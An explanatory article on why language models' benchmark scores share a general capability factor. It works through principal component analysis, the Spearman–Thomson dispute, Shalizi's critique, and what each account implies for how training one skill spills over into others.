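# Explanations of the general capability factor in language models

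## What the general capability factor is and what has to be explained

The general capability factor is a single statistical dimension that captures a large share of the differences between language models across many tests. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and outside testers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, in subjects such as law, competition mathematics and computer programming. The models that lead in one subject mostly lead in the others too, though sometimes one model is ahead in law and another in programming. Human test scores show the same pattern. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a "general intelligence" lay behind it, and psychologists still disagree about whether he was right.

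Unlike Spearman, researchers who study language models can build nearly the same model twice, with different training data, and compare the results.

### How developers make a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gave a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6.

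The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model that determine its predictions. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) cites 1.56 billion parameters for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 7.3 billion for Mistral 7B, a small model by later standards. After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The developer chooses the data mixture, meaning the proportions of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and other kinds of text.

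Post-training then further adjusts the same parameters using a smaller, more selective set of data, such as sample conversations, answers that people have ranked, and problems whose solutions a computer can check. This turns a program that continues text into one that follows instructions.

Language models are usually trained on legal and arithmetic text using the same parameters and the same loss, without a separate part of the model set aside for each subject. Training on one subject could therefore plausibly help in another, but this isn't guaranteed, because different parameters may end up mattering for different subjects.

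### Correlation, components and loadings

The correlation between two benchmarks, written *r*, is the average across models of the product of each model's two standardized scores. A standardized score is the model's score minus the models' average on that benchmark, divided by the standard deviation, so a model at the average gets 0 and a model one standard deviation above it gets 1. The correlation ranges from −1, where the best model on one benchmark is the worst on the other, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1, where each model's two standardized scores are equal.

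Correlations between benchmark scores, and the general factor, describe a set of models rather than any single model, so a different choice of models can give a different result. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a long span of releases will tend to correlate highly with each other.

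A set of tests has a positive manifold when the scores on all of them correlate positively with one another. For language models, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds the practical condition that each pair of benchmarks must have at least five models in common.

Principal component analysis condenses such a set of correlations. It looks for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variance, and this sum is the first principal component. The variance of the component is its eigenvalue. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could enlarge the variance by enlarging the weights.)

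Suppose that five benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.5. No benchmark stands out, so the best weights are equal, and each is 1/√5, or about 0.45. To find the variance of the component, start with the plain sum of the five standardized scores. Each score contributes a variance of 1, which makes 5, and each of the 20 ordered pairs contributes its correlation of 0.5, which makes another 10. The plain sum therefore has a variance of 15, and the weights of 1/√5 divide it by 5. The eigenvalue is 3. For any number *K* of benchmarks with the same correlation *r*, the same steps give

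eigenvalue = 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*

and here 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Five standardized benchmarks have a total variance of 5, so the first component accounts for 3/5, or 60%. The other four components have an eigenvalue of 0.5 each and share the remaining 40%.

Published percentages depend on the number of benchmarks as well as on how strongly they correlate. The first component always explains at least 1/*K* of the variance, so it would explain 20% with five benchmarks even if they were uncorrelated. If the correlation stays at *r* = 0.5, the share falls from 60% with five benchmarks to 52.5% with twenty.

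Real scores come close to this case. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics problems, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, or 90% of the variance, the value the formula gives if every pair of benchmarks correlates at about 0.875. The weights were nearly equal, between 0.44 and 0.46. Nineteen models is a small sample, and Krakauer treats most of the results as provisional.

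A loading measures how strongly a test is related to a factor, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). For a principal component, it is the correlation between the test and the component, which equals the weight multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. In the invented example, that is 0.45 × √3, or about 0.77. Krakauer uses "loading" to mean the weight. By the definition used here, those five benchmarks have loadings of about 0.95.

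Strictly, a component is only a sum of scores, while a factor is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model assumes. *AI Cartography* (2026) states the simplest such model, with one general factor *g* behind every question on every benchmark:

score = loading × *g* + remainder

The remainder is specific to that question or test. Under this model the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so five tests that all correlate at 0.5 have loadings of √0.5, or 0.71. The factor then accounts for half of the variance, while the first principal component accounted for 60%, because a component mixes what the tests share with what is specific to each. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, prefers factor analysis for this reason. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that this mixing ties a component too closely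 to the benchmarks used to compute it. For most purposes the two methods lead to the same conclusions about language models, but their percentages are not interchangeable.

Language models' scores on different tests are strongly and positively correlated, a pattern called a positive manifold. Across 591 models and twelve tests, Ilić and Gignac found that every correlation was positive, with a mean of 0.73, and that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Zhu compared configurations of recent models, each being one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Across 96 configurations and twelve newer benchmarks, Zhu found that the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance.

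For comparison, Ilić and Gignac put the general factor in human test scores at 40 to 50%.

### Three separate questions

People who ask why there is a general factor may be asking about any of three things.

The correlation question is why models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. An answer need not mention anything inside a model. For example, later models may have had more data of every kind.

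The mechanism question is whether something inside the models causes the pattern, such as an internal feature that serves many tasks or a small set of components that many behaviours depend on. Krakauer uses terms from psychology to distinguish "psychometric *g*", a regularity in test scores, from "psychological *g*", a real capacity that explains the regularity. A common inferential mechanism that comes from the architecture or the training objective would count as psychological *g*. If the pattern came only from overlap in the training text, or from the trend for newer models to be better, there would be only psychometric *g*. Fitting the one-factor equation does not show which is present, since five tests that all correlate with each other at 0.5 fit it perfectly whatever made them correlate.

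The spillover question is how training or withholding one ability affects a model's other abilities. Spillover is the change in those other abilities, and isolating a skill means raising or withholding it with little or no spillover. This question has the most direct practical use. A developer who wants a model to be good at chemistry would like the gain to spread, but a developer who wants to keep some piece of dangerous chemistry out of a model would like its other abilities to be unaffected.

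### Why the correlations do not settle spillover

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. To a first approximation, benchmark scores look the same in both worlds. The history of AI has examples of each kind. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else, which leans toward the contingent world. Early language models that had only learned to predict web text overtook specialized systems on many language tasks, which leans toward the deep world.

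In an invented example, three developers train models on French and arithmetic. Developer A uses 10 units of text per subject, B uses 20 and C uses 30. In the contingent world, a model's score in a subject is twice the number of units its developer used for that subject. In the deep world, its score in each subject is the total number of units across both. In both worlds, A's model scores 20 in each subject, B's scores 40 and C's scores 60, so the correlation between the subjects is exactly 1 and the first component accounts for all of the variance.

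Now let developer B change the data and train again.

| Change to B's training data | French / arithmetic, contingent world | French / arithmetic, deep world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| Add 10 units of French | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 |
| Move 10 units from arithmetic to French | 60 / 20 | 40 / 40 |
| Withhold French | 0 / 40 | 20 / 20 |

B can isolate French completely in the contingent world but not at all in the deep world. There, extra French training raises the arithmetic score just as much as the French score, and a model that has never seen French still scores 20 in it but loses half its arithmetic score. Nobody could have predicted from the original three pairs of scores which of these would happen.

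The third row is easy to misread. The total amount of text stays fixed, so adding French means removing arithmetic. The drop in arithmetic from 40 to 20 comes entirely from the missing arithmetic text, not from any harm done by the French. Anyone claiming spillover therefore has to state what the experimenter held fixed.

The original scores can't distinguish the two worlds because all three developers divided their data evenly. Suppose A had used 30 units of French and 10 of arithmetic, and C the reverse. In the contingent world, A would score 60 in French and 20 in arithmetic, and C would score 20 and 60. The correlation across the three models would be −1. In the deep world, every score would be 40. Scores can therefore provide some evidence about spillover when developers specialize, but companies that sell general assistants have good reason to improve all abilities together.

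The same problem arises in psychology, where a correlation between people may not hold within each person. In *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor*, Naefgen and Gaschler (2022) give the example of typing. Faster typists may also be more accurate, because some people are simply good at typing, yet one person followed over many sessions may make more errors in the faster ones. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* explains more generally that two performances that depend on the same limited resource can correlate positively between people, because some people have more of the resource than others. Sometimes the two comparisons do agree. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, and a child who grows taller also gets heavier. But the agreement has to be checked, and *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* lists general intelligence among the cases where some psychologists infer causes within each person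 directly from differences between people.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults do nine cognitive tasks on 100 occasions over about six months. They compared the correlations between people with the correlations across each person's days. The general factor was much less prominent within persons than between them, and the within-person patterns differed from one person to the next. Day-to-day variation is different from the effects of training, so the study does not show how practice on one task carries over to others, and it provides no direct evidence about language models. In this case, though, the structure found by comparing individuals was a poor guide to what varied within one.

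The counterpart for language models is to compare versions of one model that differ only in the training data for a single skill.

### Five accounts of the factor

The general factor has five proposed explanations, and more than one could be true at once. They differ most in what they imply about spillover.

On the summary account, the factor is a convenient average of many scores and needs no single cause. The overlapping-subskills account, which goes back to Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson, holds that each test draws on a sample of many small elements of ability, which Thomson called bonds, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. On the composite-skills account, many abilities require several simpler subskills to work together, so a gain or a weakness in one subskill affects every ability built on it. On the quantization account, knowledge comes in discrete units, called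 quanta, which models learn in roughly the same order, the most useful first, so models differ mainly in how many quanta they have learned. On the compression account, a model has a limited number of parameters and must therefore reuse the same internal features for many tasks.

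## The view that the factor is a summary and needs no single cause

On the summary account, the most modest of the five, the general factor is just a convenient average. Its supporters argue that positive correlations automatically produce a general factor, whatever caused them, and that language models' scores could correlate for reasons unrelated to any general ability inside the models.

### Why a general factor always appears

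If all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, the first principal component has a positive weight on every test. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about square tables of positive numbers.

The variance of a weighted sum of standardized scores is the total, over all ordered pairs of tests, of

(weight of first test) × (weight of second test) × (correlation between them)

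where each test also pairs with itself, at a correlation of 1. Suppose that some weights are positive and others negative. Each pair with opposite signs then subtracts from the variance. Flipping the negative weights to positive turns every subtraction into an addition, and the squares of the weights still add up to 1. So the mixed weights can't have been the ones that give the greatest variance. With two tests that correlate at 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.6 give a variance of 0.52, while weights of 0.8 and 0.6 give 1.48. No weight can be zero either, because a component's weight on each test is proportional to the sum of all the weights, each multiplied by that test's correlation, and this sum is positive.

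Finding a general factor therefore adds nothing to the finding that the correlations are positive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this point central to his case against human general intelligence in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). He compares psychologists who choose tests that correlate and then discover a general factor to someone who lists square numbers and discovers that none is prime.

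The theorem does not determine how large the first component will be, so Shalizi ran simulations. He drew the correlations between five imaginary tests at random between 0 and 1, discarded any table that no real data could produce, and generated scores for 1,000 imaginary test-takers. In the first table, a single factor accounted for 55.9% of the variance. The average across a thousand tables was 47.1%, and it was 28.9% when the correlations were capped at 0.5. Shalizi puts the typical figure for real intelligence tests at around a third.

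Random tables do this well because saying that the first component explains most of the variance is nearly the same as saying that the average correlation is high. Equal weights on *K* tests always give a variance of 1 + (*K* − 1) × (average correlation), and the first component's variance is at least that large. The correlations in Shalizi's first table average 0.46, so its first component must account for at least 57% of the variance. (The 55.9% is for a factor, not a component.) *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?* (2021), a paper on the internal representations of language models, uses the fact that the eigenvalue can't exceed the largest row total in the table, which here caps the share at 70%.

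Positive correlations also do not mean that one dimension is enough. Heene (2008), in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh*, considers two sets of tests that correlate within each set but not between them. Suppose instead that the sets are weakly linked, with five tests in each and correlations of 0.5 within a set and 0.05 between sets. Every correlation is positive, so the first component weights all ten tests positively, and it accounts for 32.5% of the variance. The second component, which contrasts the two sets, accounts for 27.5%. Someone who reported only the first would miss the two nearly separate abilities. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007) makes the general point that a set of positively related tests can need any number of dimensions.

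Heene also calls a *large* first component a mathematical tautology, which goes too far. The first component is always the largest, but it can still account for a small share of the variance.

If one factor produced all the correlations, each correlation should equal the product of the two tests' loadings. This is a stricter check than the size of the first component, and Shalizi's random table fails it badly. For the first and fifth tests, the product is 0.52 but the correlation is 0.24. So we learn more from a set of benchmarks that passes this check than from one that only has a large first component. Passing still doesn't identify the cause, because Godfrey Thomson's model of many independent bonds can match a factor model's correlations arbitrarily closely, as Shalizi notes in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010).

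The best-known reply is *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, in which a blogger called Dalliard accuses Shalizi of misstating key facts and leaving out the best evidence for general intelligence. But a post on the forum LessWrong, also called *g a statistical myth*, suggests that the two are answering different questions. Shalizi denies that positive correlations reveal a single underlying cause, while Dalliard maintains that people can be ranked on a single useful scale however the brain works. Both can be right, and if they are, the general factor is a good summary whose cause is still unknown.

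Shalizi argues that a large general factor is no evidence for a single ability, just as a clock that stopped at twelve is no evidence that it is noon. His argument leaves open that a single ability may exist anyway.

For language models, the argument leaves the positive correlations between benchmarks unexplained. Shalizi can explain the correlations between intelligence tests, at least partly, by how psychologists choose the tests. In the first random table, for example, leaving out the worst-fitting test, which had a loading of only 0.28, raised the factor's share of the variance from 55.9% to 67.9%. But benchmark designers mostly pick subjects because users care about them, and they are unlikely to have chosen law and programming because the scores correlate.

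### Causes outside the models

Shalizi gives an example about people in a footnote. Suppose that verbal, spatial and problem-solving ability sit in separate parts of the brain, depend on different genes, and can each be trained without affecting the others. They could still correlate, because nutrition, illness and stress affect all three, and children who get good schooling in one usually get good schooling in the others. The general factor would then be something like the quality of a child's upbringing.

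The release date of a language model could play the same part. Take two skills that have nothing to do with each other, and suppose that a model's score in each is its release year plus some luck:

score in skill A = year + noise A

score in skill B = year + noise B

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of the year. Suppose the year has a variance of 4, as it would with equal numbers of models from seven consecutive years, and each noise term has a variance of 1. The two scores share only the year, so their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) is 4. Each score has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The correlation is the covariance divided by this variance, 4/5 = 0.8.

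Twelve unrelated skills built this way would have a first component that accounts for 82% of the variance, slightly more than the 79.4% that Zhu found across twelve real benchmarks. (Zhu compared only recent models, so release year probably didn't produce the 79.4%.) The unrelated skills would also pass the strict check for a single factor, with a loading of 0.89 on every test. Yet improving one skill in such a model would not improve the others.

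The correlation in the example depends heavily on the choice of models. With equal numbers of models from two consecutive years, the variance of the year is only 0.25, and the correlation drops to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Within a single year, the correlation is zero. In real benchmark scores, release date is only part of the explanation. When Krakauer removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

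Another candidate is compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) imagine a team that publishes a benchmark called IntelliBench, claims that it measures general intelligence, and offers as proof that its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. The correlation shows that the benchmarks have something in common, but that might be only model size and the amount of training data. And if the older benchmarks never measured intelligence, agreement with them counts against IntelliBench. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns likewise expects the first principal component of benchmark scores to be largely a proxy for model size.

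Krakauer also describes a feedback loop that human testing lacks. Benchmark designers know what current models can do, and developers know which benchmarks people will judge them by, so developers work on all of those benchmarks.

That last cause operates in Epoch AI's contingent world, where developers improve many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Epoch AI writes that in such a world "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Models would keep improving at most things only while investment kept growing and developers kept spending some of it on each ability. In the deep world, a single investment would raise every score.

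Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world. Its analysis found a small second component that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at agentic tasks and less good at advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence. It gives more weight to developers' current spending on specialized training data, such as simulated work environments for particular industries, because they would have less reason to buy this data if general training already carried over to such work. This isn't decisive either, because training in one such environment might help a lot in others.

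### An index or a trait

Measurement researchers distinguish two ways to read a general factor. In a reflective model, a trait causes the scores. For example, a fever raises the readings of a thermometer under the tongue and another under the arm, and the readings agree because the same fever caused both. In a formative model, the scores make up the quantity, as prices make up a consumer price index. If rents go up, the index goes up, but the index does not then raise the price of bread.

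The two readings have different consequences:

| | Reflective: a trait causes the scores | Formative: the scores make up an index |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores have to correlate? | Yes, if they all measure the trait well | No, though they may |
| What does dropping one test do? | Makes the measurement a little less precise | Changes what the index is an index of |
| What follows if training raises one score alone? | The test has stopped measuring the trait properly | The index rises by that test's weight |
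| How could a developer raise all the scores? | By raising the trait | By raising each one |

A first principal component is formative because it is defined as a weighted sum of scores. The one-factor equation is reflective because it treats *g* as a cause of the scores. But the equation also fits perfectly in the release-year example, where *g* is the release year.

Sühr and colleagues give an example that shows how much the choice between a reflective and a formative reading matters. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model further on legal questions raises its average score. Counting only these two subjects, a gain of 10 percentage points in law raises the average by 8.5 points, and the same gain in chemistry raises it by 1.5. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to claim that the extra legal training made the model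 more generally intelligent, and on a reflective reading that claim would be absurd. On a formative reading the higher score is not odd, because an index rises when one of its parts does. Law counts for more than chemistry only because MMLU has more law questions.

They conclude that a benchmark cannot be assumed to measure the same thing in two models tuned on different data. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, two models can have the same average score but quite different abilities.

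Capability need not be formative just because the usual ways of adding it up are. A doctor could average ten thermometer readings from a feverish patient into an index, and the fever would still have caused all ten to be high.

### Capability has no natural unit

A trait that causes scores should come in amounts, and it would be useful to know how much of it each model has. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no current measure provides this. Such a measure would need an interval scale, on which each one-unit step is the same increase. Degrees Celsius are an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores can usually rank two models, but they don't show how far apart the models are.

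Lewis's main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that Epoch AI computes for each model from dozens of benchmarks. The index assumes that

score = σ(discrimination × (capability − difficulty))

where the difficulty and the discrimination belong to the benchmark, and discrimination is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With a discrimination of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is 2 units above it scores 88%, and one that is 4 units above it scores 98%. The curve therefore makes the step from 50% to 88% exactly as large as the step from 88% to 98%.

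The steps are equal because of the choice of a logistic curve. With a straight line, the first step would be almost four times as large as the second. Lewis cites a comparison in which the logistic curve and a straight line with cut-off ends fitted the benchmark scores about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variance respectively.

Lewis admits that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend. A bigger problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new tests that can distinguish the current leading models, and if these tests are more sensitive to small differences than the old ones, steady progress can look like an acceleration. Statisticians can tell real acceleration from this effect only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, they can recover only the order of the models.

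Other measures also have problems. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the gain between these two models would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a sign that time horizon is the wrong scale for capability, though it may have other uses.

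The factor's lack of natural units fits the summary account, because indexes don't have natural units either. Lewis points out that there is no correct answer to how much mathematics should count against verbal skill, and that adding a batch of hard programming benchmarks tilts the index towards models that are good at programming. But Lewis is more confident in the single axis than in its units, and a real cause can lack a good scale for a long time. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differed in the sizes of their degrees long before physicists had a theory of heat, although temperature was real all along.

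The missing scale also affects any measurement of spillover. Suppose that extra training in French lifts a model from 50% to 60% in French and from 90% to 95% in arithmetic. In percentage points, the gain in arithmetic is half as large as the gain in French. On the logistic curve, with equal discriminations, it is nearly twice as large. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether arithmetic improved or which of two versions of a model scores higher on the same benchmark.

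### Which causes the account denies

Someone who holds that the general factor needs no single cause must still accept that something causes the correlations. In the release-year example, a single variable, the year, is behind all of them. The year stands for whatever improved from one year to the next, such as chips, data and training methods. A common driver outside the models, such as a developer's budget, is still a cause.

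A supporter of the summary account has to deny only that a single ability inside a model produces its scores on many tests, and that a change in one skill by itself changes another. The supporter can accept that the training budget raises all the skills, as long as it raises each by a separate route.

Compute is an awkward case because the developer's spending is external to the model but changes the model internally. Suppose that a developer trains on twice as much text, with the same data mixture, and the scores in French and arithmetic both go up. A supporter of the summary account will say that the additional French text improved French, the additional arithmetic text improved arithmetic, and one budget paid for both. An opponent will say that the longer training improved something that both subjects use. Both explanations fit the scores, but the two sides disagree about whether arithmetic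 would also have improved if all the additional text had been French.

Supporters also have to be careful about what counts as investing in a skill. The skills that early language models picked up from web text seem to be evidence against the contingent account. Supporters can answer that web text contains some of nearly everything, so developers had invested in those skills without meaning to. That may well be true, but if any improvement can count as the result of investment after the fact, published scores cannot refute the account.

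Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer has trained on, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. It notes two problems with doing this. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model, and the benchmarks that attract attention tend to be ones the best models do badly on. Experimenters who control the training data avoid the first problem.

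### What follows for training one skill

If the account is right, each skill requires its own data and compute, and a developer can improve one without improving the others. Adding chemistry text while leaving everything else as it was should improve only chemistry, and withholding it should weaken only chemistry, as long as the developer doesn't replace it with other text.

Taken strictly, this means there is no spillover at all, so one well-controlled experiment showing clear spillover between two subjects would refute it. Few people would defend the strict version, since a model that can't read English will fail a chemistry test written in English. The looser version is that, once a model has such basics, spillover is small compared with the gain in the skill the developer trained. This is harder to refute, but it still conflicts with the deep world.

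The account also implies that the general factor depends on how developers behave. Suppose a model's score in each skill is its developer's general level of spending plus an amount that reflects how much the developer favoured that skill. For a given variance in spending, the correlation between two skills then depends on how much developers differ in what they favour, and on whether favouring one skill takes resources away from the other.

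| Variance of the favouring | Correlation if favouring one skill does not affect the other | Correlation if a gain in one costs the same amount in the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

As long as developers differ mainly in how much they spend, scores on different tasks correlate strongly and the general factor is large. The factor should shrink if developers begin to specialize or all come to spend about the same. If a single ability governed every task, the factor would stay large however developers divided their money.

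In Krakauer's data, the factor shrinks over time, as the summary account implies. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the seven released over the next six months, and 64% among the four released after that, when developers had begun to release models specialized for reasoning. Krakauer says that four models are far too few to settle anything. The benchmarks were also getting too easy for the best models. When every model scores near the top, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which would also shrink the factor.

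## Overlapping subskills and Thomson's bonds model

Tests as different as a law exam and a programming test may both require a model to follow a long list of conditions and spot the one exception that changes the answer. On the overlapping-subskills account, tests correlate because they share subskills like these, which are smaller abilities that a task draws on and other tasks may also use. No subskill has to serve every test, as long as each pair of tests shares some.

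Supporters of this account, unlike supporters of the summary account, expect training a model on law to improve its programming to the extent that the two share subskills. Godfrey Thomson's bonds model quantifies this effect.

### The dispute between Spearman and Thomson

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, argued for a general intelligence from the pattern of correlations between tests. When he ordered the tests suitably, the correlations decreased steadily along each row and down each column of the table, and the ratio between any two columns was nearly constant. Psychologists call this pattern a hierarchy. A single factor would produce it, because each correlation would be the product of the two tests' loadings on that factor. Spearman took a good hierarchy as proof of a general factor.

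Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, got an equally good hierarchy from dice. He imagined ten tests that depended on 145 elements of ability, each represented by a die. Of the dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 each counted towards more than one but at most five. One throw of all 145 dice gave one imaginary boy's scores on the ten tests. Test *d*, for example, used 20 dice and test *e* used 21, with five in common, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

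Thomson and his students threw the dice 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys, then applied Spearman's own formula for the similarity of the columns. A perfect hierarchy scores 1, and the dice scored 1.04, which is possible because the formula corrects for small samples. The correlations expected in theory from the dice differed from those of a true general factor by only 0.016 on average, and Thomson estimated that it would take at least a thousand boys to begin to tell the two apart. He called the existence of general ability an open question, because the calculations fitted a general factor and overlapping smaller ones equally well.

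Thomson had chosen by hand which dice went with which test, and he admitted that the arrangement was not random. Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, objected that such arrangements were arbitrary and artificial. But by then Thomson had a stronger version of his model, in which elements are assigned to tests at random. Tredoux (2025), a critic of Thomson, considers the dispute one-sided because Thomson kept publishing papers on it while Spearman seldom replied.

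### How random overlap produces a general factor

Thomson (1951) set out the mature theory in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*. A mind can form a very large number *N* of bonds. Test *i* uses a fraction *p*ᵢ of them, which Thomson called the test's richness.

The simplest version assumes that people differ on each bond independently of every other bond, that all bonds vary equally, and that a score is the sum of the bonds the test uses. Give each bond a variance of 1. Test *i* adds up *p*ᵢ*N* independent bonds, so its variance is *p*ᵢ*N*, and the variance of test *j* is *p*ⱼ*N*. If each test draws its bonds at random, a bond that test *i* uses has a probability *p*ⱼ of being in test *j* too. The two tests therefore share about *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* bonds. Only shared bonds add to the covariance, so

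correlation = *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*N* / √(*p*ᵢ*N* × *p*ⱼ*N*) = √*p*ᵢ × √*p*ⱼ

The one-factor equation gives the same result if each test's loading is √*p*. The number of bonds cancels out.

If a mind has 10,000 bonds, four tests might use 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of them. The tests' loadings are then 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Tests 1 and 2 use 6,400 and 4,900 bonds and share 3,136, so they correlate at 3,136/√(6,400 × 4,900), or 0.56. The other correlations are 0.48 (tests 1 and 3), 0.40 (1 and 4), 0.42 (2 and 3), 0.35 (2 and 4) and 0.30 (3 and 4).

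Spearman's later check for a general factor was the tetrad difference, which he calculated for sets of four tests:

*r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ − *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃

With a single factor, both products of correlations equal the product of the same four loadings, so their difference is zero. This can be checked without calculating the loadings. Here the difference is 0.48 × 0.35 − 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 − 0.168 = 0. The four tests meet the single-factor condition exactly, although only 282 of the 10,000 bonds are used in all four.

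The tetrad difference is zero only on average, and Thomson calculated how much it differs from zero across particular random draws of bonds. He first took a mind with six bonds and tests that used five, four, three and two of them. Over all possible draws, the tetrad difference averaged exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.20. When he doubled the number of bonds in the mind and in each test, the standard deviation over the 1,078,110 cases fell to 0.13. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of bonds in the mind, so with 10,000 bonds the standard deviation would be about 0.004.

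Thomson thought that such orderly correlations showed how little structure the mind has, while Spearman's followers thought they revealed how it is built. The correlations are orderly only if tests can draw on any combination of bonds with equal ease. If some bonds tended to go together, as those for language might, tests would draw on separate sub-pools, and a single factor would no longer fit.

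*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracts eight factors from language models' benchmark scores, including reading and summarizing documents, specialized domain knowledge, and social and ethical judgment. These factors are something like a list of sub-pools for language models. They are weak evidence that the sub-pools are separate, because the analysis used varimax, a method that keeps factors uncorrelated and would have spread any general factor across the eight.

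### What training one test does to the others

Suppose a developer trains a model on test 1 until its score rises by one standard deviation, and the training raises all 6,400 of the test's bonds equally. Test 1 has a standard deviation of √6,400 = 80 points, so each bond rises by 80/6,400 = 0.0125. Test 2 uses 3,136 of these bonds, so the model's score on it rises by 3,136 × 0.0125 = 39.2 points. Test 2 has a standard deviation of 70 points, so this is a gain of 0.56 standard deviations.

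In the bonds model, the spillover between any two tests equals the correlation between them, so a table of correlations also gives the spillovers.

In the one-factor model, training can raise the score on test 1 by one standard deviation in two ways. It can raise *g* by 1/0.8 = 1.25 standard deviations, which also raises test 2 by 0.7 × 1.25, or about 0.88. Or it can raise only the part specific to test 1, which leaves test 2 unchanged.

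| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds the test uses | 6,400 | 4,900 | 3,600 | 2,500 |
| Loading | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gain in standard deviations if training raises all of test 1's bonds evenly | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gain if training raises *g* | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Gain if training raises only what is specific to test 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of its own bonds that each test keeps if the developer removes all of test 1's bonds | 0% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

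Real training is unlikely to raise every bond evenly, and the spillover depends on which bonds it raises. If all the improvement is in bonds that tests 1 and 2 share, both scores rise by 80 points, which is 1.14 standard deviations on test 2. If it is all in bonds that test 2 doesn't use, test 2 gains nothing. When training favours neither shared nor unshared bonds, test 2's expected gain is 0.56 standard deviations, equal to the correlation between the tests.

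To improve test 1 without spillover, the developer would have to raise only the bonds that no other test uses. Tests 2, 3 and 4 leave 51%, 64% and 75% of all bonds unused, so the fraction of test 1's bonds that none of them uses is 0.51 × 0.64 × 0.75, or about 24%. Each of these 1,567 bonds would have to rise about four times as far as before. This becomes impractical with more tests. If there were ten other tests and each used 36% of the bonds, only about 1% of test 1's bonds would be unused by the others.

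Removing a skill that draws on many bonds damages other tests more than removing a narrow one. Removing test 1's bonds leaves every other test with 36% of its own, while removing test 4's leaves every other test with 75%.

Leaving out the training text for a skill doesn't remove all of its bonds, because the language model can learn the shared ones from other text. Suppose the model learns a bond completely from any subject that uses it. If the developer leaves out all the text for test 1, the model still learns 76% of test 1's bonds from the other three subjects, and it learns all of the bonds for those subjects. Under the same assumption, a model trained without text on dangerous chemistry would still learn most of the bonds that dangerous chemistry uses.

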